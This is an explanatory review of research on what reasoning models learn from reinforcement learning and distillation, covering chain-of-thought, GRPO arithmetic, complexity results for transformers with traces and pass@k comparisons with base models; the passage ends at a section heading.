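# Do reasoning models learn general problem-solving procedures or chain together learned heuristics?

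## What reasoning models do, and three accounts of what they learn

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. Developers make one by further training a model that already predicts text well, largely on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI announced the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024. In May 2026, a later OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* contrasts that success with studies in which reasoning models failed under surprisingly simple conditions.

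Hardly anyone doubts that the extra training raises scores, but researchers disagree about what the model learns from it. It may learn methods that work on problems of any kind, a way of chaining many narrow tricks, or a better sense of when to use skills it already had.

### Predicting text, one token at a time

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model as a model that estimates a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Language models produce essays, computer programs and proofs by repeating these steps.

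A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. This training favors true statements over false ones only to the extent that true statements are more common in the text.

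A model that must answer a question immediately has very little room to work through it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model immediately answered that 27 apples were left, which is a plausible number for this sort of problem, but the correct answer is 9. An answer like this resembles a learned intuition. It comes quickly and without any working, draws on long exposure to similar cases, and is often good on familiar ones.

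Wei and colleagues then changed only the prompt. They put eight worked examples before the question, each with its steps spelled out, and the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, this "chain-of-thought prompting" more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. It helped only models of around 100 billion weights; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. An earlier form of the idea was the use of "scratchpads" for intermediate computation, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) credits to Nye and colleagues.

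Two of their control experiments tested why the steps helped. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra output but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer, so the steps might activate relevant knowledge, but the model could not use them to work out the answer. Both versions scored about as well as direct answering. For those models, on those problems, the improvement seems to have come from the content written before the answer.

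Kojima and colleagues showed that large models could be prompted to work step by step without worked examples. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% in an OpenAI model already trained to follow instructions, and from 12.5% to 43.0% in PaLM, which had no such training. Commonsense questions showed no comparable gain. One added sentence could therefore produce step-by-step working two years before anyone sold a reasoning model, and any claim about what later training adds has to use that prompted performance as its baseline.

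### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

With o1, developers trained the working itself instead of relying on the prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports using reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, on the model's chain of thought, the text now usually called the reasoning trace. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard exam for strong high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering.

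OpenAI wrote that o1 learns to recognise and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to change approach when one is failing. The announcement supports this with scores and sample traces, but neither can show whether o1 learned new skills or just uses old ones more often. Outsiders could not check this themselves because OpenAI withheld the raw traces from users and showed a summary instead.

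In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek opened the subject to study by releasing models together with a description of their training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To make R1-Zero, the more instructive of the two main models, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no human-written solutions to imitate. It rewarded the model for giving a correct final answer and for putting its working and answer between the right tags. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and came to include checks of earlier steps and alternative approaches.

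The paper presents this as a model that develops advanced strategies by itself. According to an appendix, however, the base model's training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek concludes that the model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek explains that this exposure let the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning could then identify and strengthen the good ones. Selecting good candidates is a more modest achievement than inventing a strategy, and R1-Zero's scores are consistent with either.

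### One update, with numbers

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) contrasts it with training on human preferences. In RLVR, a program checks whether the work is correct, so the method suits mathematics and code. DeepSeek used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced.

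Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and the current model produces four answers.

- Answer A works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and gives 408.
- Answer B also starts with 17 × 20 = 340, then slips on 17 × 4 and gives 398.
- Answer C gives 418 with no working.
- Answer D writes 17 × 20 = 340 and stops there.

The checker looks at the final number only. A gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the form of reward that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out. GRPO then scores each answer against its own group:

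advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Answer A's advantage is 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make every token of A more probable at its position, and every token of B, C and D less probable.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. This is crude because B's update pushes down its sound opening step along with its slip. But A, B and D all open by splitting 24 into 20 and 4. Ignoring differences in length, the net push on that step is 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58, or about +0.57, so it becomes more likely, while the slip, the blind guess and the early stop become less likely. Over thousands of problems, this process separates useful steps from useless ones, even though nobody grades individual steps. It also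 reinforces habits that merely tend to accompany right answers.

The size of the push depends on how rare right answers are. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong one.

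GRPO limits changes to the model in two ways. First, it computes the ratio ρ between a token's new probability and its probability when the model produced the answer. It then maximises the smaller of ρ times the advantage and the same product with ρ confined between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in answer A by more than a fifth doesn't increase the objective any further. DeepSeek set a far looser bound for R1. Second, GRPO penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore put no fixed limit on how far the model could move from the base.

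RLVR can strengthen only what the model produces in its own attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that problem. This gives some reason to suspect that RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, but it doesn't settle the question. Each update changes what the model is likely to write next time, so a solution it could not find at the start may appear occasionally after a thousand steps, and later regularly. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens.

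### Distillation, and why most models are mixtures

In distillation, a developer skips the trial and error by training one model to imitate the traces of another, usually stronger, model. Training raises the probability of each token in a finished trace, as in ordinary text prediction. The main difference from RLVR, where a model learns only from its own attempts, is that the trace may contain steps the model would never have produced itself. DeepSeek used traces from its large models to train several smaller reasoning models, which avoided the expense of running large-scale reinforcement learning on them.

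Full-size models often combine imitation and reinforcement learning too. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the version meant for users, in four stages: imitation of a few thousand readable traces, reinforcement learning, imitation of selected outputs, and more reinforcement learning. The second round of imitation used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). After the first round, the model solved 59.0% of AIME problems, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%, so copying the look of good reasoning from a small set of examples was evidently not enough. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%.

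The term "reasoning model" can refer to a model trained by trial and error, by imitation, or by both, so an experiment on one kind may provide little evidence about another.

### Fast and slow thinking

People often explain reasoning models with a distinction from psychology between System 1 thinking, which is quick, automatic and associative, and System 2 thinking, which is slow, effortful and used sparingly. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made these names familiar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) traces modern versions of the theory to work by Wason and Evans in the 1970s and notes that it remains controversial. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues described multi-step problems as "system-2" tasks, and *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes language models as evolving from System 1 processing towards System 2. This framing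 easily leads to the view that pretraining builds intuition and reinforcement learning adds a deliberate reasoner on top.

The comparison with human thinking is partly right. An immediate answer resembles a snap judgement, while a reasoning trace, like deliberate thought, is slow and sequential, and it takes a lot of compute. R1 also uses fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, much as people save effort.

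A reasoning model has no second system. Its slow process is the same network run repeatedly, with its earlier output as part of its input. Even in the most careful-looking trace, every token comes from the same kind of quick prediction that produced the 27 apples. Training doesn't separate the fast and slow processes either, since RLVR adjusts the same weights that produce the fast answers.

This brings the models closer to a minority view in psychology. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reviews the work of Mercier and Sperber, who came to reject the assumption that intuition and reasoning come from two mechanisms. In their words, "reasoning is a use of intuitive inferences about reasons". *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) takes an old objection to the two-system theory from Newell, Lagnado and Shanks. If System 2 steps in only when there is a problem,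 something must first detect the problem, and detecting it already takes analysis. In a reasoning model, the decision to stop and check a result is one more next-token prediction, and the model can learn to make that decision well or badly regardless of how good it is at checking.

The psychologists Evans and Stanovich, who defend the two-type theory, call it a fallacy to equate fast thinking with error and slow thinking with correct answers. The same caution applies to reasoning models, which can reach a wrong answer after a long trace or a right one quickly.

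### Three accounts

The rival accounts are easiest to tell apart with a simple example, such as a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. On the web, a shift of 13 is common and a shift of 11 is rare.

On the first account, reasoning training teaches **general procedures**, which apply the same steps whatever the content or length of the problem. A model with such a procedure would count 11 places as easily as 13.

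On the second account, it teaches **chained heuristics**. A heuristic is a learned rule, such as a remembered table for the shift of 13, that works on a limited family of inputs and isn't guaranteed to work on others. The trace links many such rules, with the text so far triggering each one, and the chain succeeds when every rule is applied to a familiar kind of input.

The third, the **orchestration account**, is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use steps that the base model could already perform. The base model can shift a letter and check a word, and training gets it to do these at the right moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) state this account most clearly in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They had a base model write the text and used signals from its reasoning-trained counterpart to decide when to nudge it towards a behaviour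 such as verifying or backtracking (dropping one approach to try another). This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the counterpart was trained purely by reinforcement learning, and 11% when it was distilled. They take this as a sign that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, teaches new steps.

The three accounts lead to different expectations on four kinds of test.

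| Test | General procedures | Chained heuristics | Orchestration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Accuracy declines only as small slips add up | Accuracy drops once the problem leaves familiar lengths and patterns | Better checking extends the reach, up to the limit of the base model's single steps |
| Unfamiliar subjects | Gains carry over wherever the model has the necessary facts | Gains stay close to the trained subjects | Gains carry over where the base model already has the steps |
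| Many samples from the base model | Some problems stay out of its reach | It solves those where its existing rules happen to line up | It catches up, given enough attempts |
| Deleted trace steps | Losing a result that later steps need spoils the answer | Little harm where the text served only as a cue | Losing a decision point hurts more than losing a routine step |

Other factors can affect the results of all these tests. For example, if a model follows a general procedure but gets each step right only 99% of the time and never checks its work, it will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. A collapse on long problems therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on heuristics. Better evidence would be the shape of the decline, and whether the model does much worse on problems of the same length but unfamiliar form.

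The test with many samples compares the two models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and the result depends on how large a k one considers fair. The deletion test is the weakest of the four because a chain of heuristics may also pass numbers from one step to the next, in which case removing a step does as much damage as it would to a general procedure.

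The accounts also overlap. A rule that moves a letter one place is a narrow heuristic, but a model that applies it 11 times while keeping count has a general procedure for that cipher, built from a heuristic by good orchestration. It is usually more useful to ask how far beyond the training problems a skill keeps working, and which part of it came from the training.

Some researchers loosely favor one account over the others. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI is closest to the general-procedures account. He told Quanta Magazine, about the mathematical result of May 2026, that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is closest to the chained-heuristics account. His working hypothesis is that the models do "approximate retrieval" from their training text. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that the traces improve accuracy, but holds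 that the text need not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. She found in her own research that models solved visual puzzles through surface shortcuts, which puts her closer to Kambhampati, though her points about traces would also fit the orchestration account.

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "reasoning". Kempt and Lavie argue that simulated reasoning is a form of reasoning, but in the same paper they call it brittle and poorly grounded. Accepting both claims does not settle which of the three accounts is right.

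Different accounts may also be true of different skills. The same model might use a sound procedure to add long numbers, rely on remembered patterns in geometry, and succeed at programming mostly because it has learned when to run checks it could already perform. A finding about one skill in one model therefore may not hold for other skills or models.

### Why safety researchers ask

One reason is that the answer affects how broad a model's abilities become when it is trained for a narrow job. Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a range of services, each developed for a bounded task. That picture fits better if narrow training produces only narrow competence, as it mostly would if models learn to chain heuristics. If practice on mathematics teaches general procedures, a developer who wants a mathematics tool gets a model with much broader abilities.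 Orchestration is harder to place, because the breadth would come from pretraining, but practice on a narrow set of problems might still improve the use of everything else the base model can do.

The other reason is to know where a system will fail. Errors in a general procedure accumulate as the reasoning gets longer, and a developer can measure the error rate and plan for it. Heuristics fail on problems that differ from the training material, and the developer may not know which problems those are, because the trace often looks as orderly as any other. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that "you want the right answer for the right reason", referring to fields beyond mathematics and code, where no program can check the result.

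## What writing out intermediate steps can add in theory

A reasoning trace gives the model no new facts about the world, so it isn't obvious why writing one should help. The explanation lies partly in the network's design and partly in how its training text is arranged.

### A fixed number of steps per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions at once, and each position can use what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. A longer question therefore adds parallel computation without adding sequential steps. A model with 60 layers goes through 60 rounds of processing before it produces the next token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

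Some problems can be solved with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. To find out whether most cards in a pile are red, for example, a thousand people could each look at one card and vote. Tracking five cups through a long list of rearrangements is harder, because the final order depends on every rearrangement and on their sequence. People could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until only one is left. This takes about 10 rounds for a thousand rearrangements and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds still grows with the list, while a model's number of layers stays the same.

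A trace gets around the limit on serial computation. Once the model has written down the order of the cups after the first instruction, that text becomes input, and the model can use all its layers again for the second. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that depth limits the number of serial computations a model can do without a trace, and that T intermediate tokens raise this limit to T.

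They trained small transformers from scratch on the mathematical version of the cup problem. Models that learned to write out each intermediate arrangement could solve it. A control group learned from the same arrangements but could not read them back as input, and its accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from one to five. Since both groups had the same information to learn from, the benefit evidently came from feeding results back into the network. On addition modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel, shallow models in the control group handled moderately long inputs.

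### How far traces of different lengths reach

Complexity theory groups problems by the resources a solution needs as the input grows. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) treat the length of the trace as one of these resources. They let the precision of the network's numbers grow slowly with the length of the text, while Li and colleagues mainly study fixed precision, which is closer to real hardware.

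| Trace length for an input of n tokens | Slowly growing precision | Fixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | Within TC⁰ | Within AC⁰ |
| About log n tokens | Within L | Within AC⁰ |
| About n tokens | At least all regular languages | At least all regular languages |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers. Such a circuit can't compute whether a long string of bits has an odd number of ones. TC⁰ adds gates that take a majority vote, which makes counting possible. L contains the problems that can be solved with about enough working memory to hold a few positions in the input.

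Regular languages are yes-or-no questions that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer by reading the input once. The cup problem is one, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. P contains the problems an ordinary program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, such as n². P/poly is larger because it allows a different circuit for each input length.

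Very short traces add almost nothing. If the trace length grows with the logarithm of the input length, an input of 1,000 tokens gets a trace of about 10 tokens. With two possible values per token, there are only 1,024 different traces, and a circuit could try them all in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a trace of this length would help.

The proofs for long traces work by constructing a transformer that carries out the computation step by step. Li and colleagues use one token for each gate of a circuit. The network looks up the gate's two inputs, computes its output and writes it down. Merrill and Sabharwal simulate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each machine step takes one token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe how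 the network recovers the tape from the trace. It adds up the head's past moves to find the head's current position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. A polynomial number of tokens can still be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a big transformer for that long is probably impractical.

Some of this rests on unproven assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P. The cup problem is provably outside AC⁰, so a model with fixed precision needs a trace for long lists. If precision grows, that conclusion depends on a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept.

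In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove, without relying on the conjecture, that transformers with about n^1.01 trace tokens can solve some problems that they cannot solve with any fixed multiple of n. For longer traces too, any increase in the exponent makes more problems solvable. The theorem does not identify a particular everyday problem for which this is true. Known simulations between transformers and Turing machines already implied a weaker version, in which the exponent has to rise ninefold. Le and colleagues strengthen it by adding blank symbols to the input, so that the same problem counts as a longer one. If a small increase in the exponent made no new problems solvable, this padding would show that the next increase didn't either, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the weaker version.

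### Linking facts that never appeared together

Traces also help with questions that need only two or three steps, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) attributes this to the training text. The paper's example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can reach the answer through two familiar inferences instead of a single unfamiliar one.

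In general, suppose a model has often seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

Suppose B is true in 90% of cases where A is true, and C is true in 80% of cases with B and 10% of cases without it. Given A, the probability of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, which a model can work out without having seen A and C together. Prystawski and colleagues prove that an idealised learner, trained only on neighbouring pairs in such a chain, gives a less biased estimate when it goes through the intermediate variables than when it answers directly. For a distant pair, its direct answer is a uniform guess, while its chained answer is a mix of the true probability and a uniform guess.

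They also trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables, withholding 25 strongly related pairs in each world. When the training samples covered small neighbourhoods of connected variables, writing intermediate values before the answer clearly improved estimates for the withheld pairs. Writing irrelevant variables did not help. Intermediate values also helped little when each sample showed nearly the whole world or grouped variables that had little to do with each other.

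This training never rewarded reasoning, yet the models often chose useful steps by themselves. With the right neighbourhoods, 70% of their traces included enough intermediate variables to carry all the influence of the starting variable on the target, compared with 34% with the wrong ones. Simple text prediction can therefore produce both the links and some skill at choosing among them, which fits the orchestration account. The result fits the chained-heuristics account equally well, because each link was a learned local association. The worlds were also very simple and were chosen for their strong dependencies, so a model that does well in them may still fail to plan a proof.

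*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition. The model has never seen a product like 7 × 26, but it can find the answer by working out 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. In this setup, a separate rule chooses each sub-question and the model only answers it, whereas a trained reasoning model has to choose the sub-questions itself.

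### Simple predictors and costly traces

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a linear next-token predictor, which only weighs and adds its inputs, can learn from suitable traces to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that an even simpler network, a single artificial neuron run for polynomially many steps, can compute everything in P/poly.

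The difficulty moves into the training data, because the theorem requires traces that spell out the target computation in steps simple enough for the predictor. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens needed the problem's "length complexity." He also trained a fairly simple network on worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. The network had no attention, the mechanism transformers use to draw information from earlier tokens, but it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, against a reported 5.3% for GPT-4. Its training traces followed the multiplication algorithm step by step, so a person had already chosen the procedure, which was the hard part.

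Distillation can provide traces of the intermediate steps if the teacher model has good ones, but RLVR cannot. Malach's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that RLVR will find a procedure, even though some sequence of tokens would teach it.

### Chains of unreliable steps

The constructions above assume that every step is correct. If each step is right with probability p and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, a chain of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that with 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps.

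If a model gets one in 100 steps wrong, a check that catches 90% of the errors and has the model redo those steps lowers the error rate to about one in 1,000.

| Chain | 50 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no check | 60% | 0.004% |
| With a check that catches 90% of errors | 95% | 37% |

With the check, a chain can be about ten times as long and still have the same chance of success. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise the chance of success over 1,000 steps to about 90%. The whole process can therefore come close to a reliable procedure even if individual steps remain unreliable, so learning when to check could matter a great deal even if the model's basic steps never improved.

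The calculation assumes that redone steps go through the same check, that the check doesn't harm correct steps, and, most importantly, that errors are independent. Without a check, independence matters less than it seems to. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) expresses the chance of a flawless chain as the product of each step's chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect this chance, because the chain has already failed.

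A model's earlier mistakes can make its later steps less reliable, which matters a great deal when it has to recover from them. In the reasoning traces analysed in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier errors are in the context. Larger models were no better, though reasoning before answering reduced the effect. A model that redoes a step usually still has the failed attempt in its trace, so the second try may be less reliable than the first.

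Shared blind spots do more damage, and they are a real danger when the same network does both the work and the checking. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a kind that the model always gets wrong and always approves on review. Its chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is then at most about 37%, however many times it checks.

Errors seem to vary in how independent they are in practice. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, so a long trace contains far fewer risky decisions than tokens. It also argues that models' errors at those points differ from one attempt to the next, so a majority vote can remove many of them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system of language models completed more than a million steps without an error by voting on each one, although the task was the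 highly regular Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

### Why expressive power does not decide between the accounts

Kempt and Lavie say Merrill and Sabharwal's result has "vast implications" for what reasoning models can and cannot do. The limits it establishes apply more directly to trained models, because under the proof's assumptions no choice of weights lets a transformer exceed them. The positive results show only that suitable weights exist. Those weights were chosen by hand for the proofs, and training may never produce them.

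The theorems also use an unusual standard, under which a model must be right on every input of every length. This standard excludes a heuristic that handles 95% of the questions people actually ask, but it accepts a flawless procedure even if no one could train a model to follow it. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe connecting these formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

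DeepSeek's R1-Zero has the same architecture as its base model and differs only in its weights. Under the theorems, the two models have the same computational power when their traces are the same length, so only experiments can show what reinforcement learning changed.

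## Comparing trained models with many samples from their base models

Researchers can directly test what reinforcement learning changed by giving a model the same problems before and after training. A single attempt at each problem can be misleading, because a base model may fail most of the time on a problem it can solve. Researchers therefore let both models try each problem many times and count how many problems each solves at least once.

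### Pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of its pass@k on each problem. Coverage is the range of problems the model can solve within a stated number of attempts.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.01, while the trained model solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B.

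| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15.5% | 51% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% | 50% |

Training almost tripled the score on the first attempt, but the base model scores higher with eight or more attempts. The base model has only a small chance of solving B on any one attempt, but a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Researchers don't know p, so they generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k). When k equals n, one success in 1,024 attempts gives the same result as a thousand successes. A lack of successes is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with p at 0.001 fails all of 256 attempts about 77% of the time.

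### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started most of the argument with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared five base models with publicly released versions trained by RLVR. Four base models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, came from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, and the fifth was Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K's school problems to the 2024 AIME. Each model had up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the easier benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the AIME. The base models' prompts contained no worked examples.

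The trained models scored higher than their base models on every benchmark when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models matched them at tens or hundreds of attempts and then surpassed them. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

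The base models could also solve most of the problems that the trained models solved. On the AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved, plus four that the trained model missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives percentages on Omni-MATH problems held back from training and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

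| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss of coverage came later. The paper slightly overstates its results when it describes base models as consistently ahead at large k. In its comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on MATH-500, and three of them matched or beat it on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. These differences amount to a handful of problems in either direction. The loss of coverage seems to depend on how long and how hard the model is trained.

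A trained model's attempts resemble one another more than a base model's do, which could explain why extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which makes sampling more random, until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's. This slightly improved the trained model's coverage, but the base model's was still higher.

Yue and colleagues then tested whether the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. They conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

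Sixteen solutions per model on each of two AIME problems are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Averaging over tokens also hides rare tokens that a solution depends on. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1%, yet the base model would hardly ever write the solution. The overlap in solved problems is better evidence.

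Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from R1's traces, scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues attribute this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher, which agrees with Venhoff and colleagues' finding that steering a base model recovers little of what distillation adds. But R1 is far larger than the distilled model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation from that of better training material. It does show that training can raise a 7B model's pass@k even at large k.

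### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 64% of the problems. A base model guesses much better than that because it can rule out absurd values. High coverage on such a test may therefore be partly due to luck.

To check for this problem, Yue and colleagues manually read the solutions to the hardest questions. On GSM8K, the base model answered 25 questions correctly, but in less than 5% of its attempts at each one. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. On the AIME, they removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without working, and then found sound reasoning for five of the six hard problems they could judge. The programming results are also evidence that luck isn't the whole explanation, because a program must pass all of its tests.

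In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter metric and came to the opposite view. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, on five mathematics benchmarks. A smaller reasoning model judged each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

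On the ordinary score, they also found that the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes passed it. On the stricter score, the trained model kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to K = 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better test because it came out after the base model's training data was collected. The lead was much smaller on MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, because the base model soon found sound solutions too, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

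The disagreement with Yue and colleagues' hand check rests on few problems. Yue and colleagues checked six AIME problems for a 7-billion-parameter model, while Wen and colleagues tested one pair of much larger models on two exams of 30 problems each. Wen and colleagues also used a small model distilled from a version of R1 as the judge, and such a judge may be more likely to approve traces written in the careful style that reinforcement learning produces. The trained model still scored well when they required every verdict on a trace to be favourable.

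Wen and colleagues also offer an explanation of how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's traces are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer, while only 10% of flawed traces do. The average reward is 0.26. Under GRPO's formula, sound traces have an advantage of about +1.46 on average and flawed ones about −0.36, so the training favours sound reasoning overall. But a flawed trace that happens to reach the right answer gets +1.69, the same as a sound trace that does. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still came with faulty reasoning.

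The better reasoning measured by the stricter score may not be a new kind of reasoning. In that run, the improvement on the 2024 AIME appeared within the first 20 steps. Such a quick change looks more like the model applying its existing abilities more carefully.

### Longer training, and solutions with zero probability

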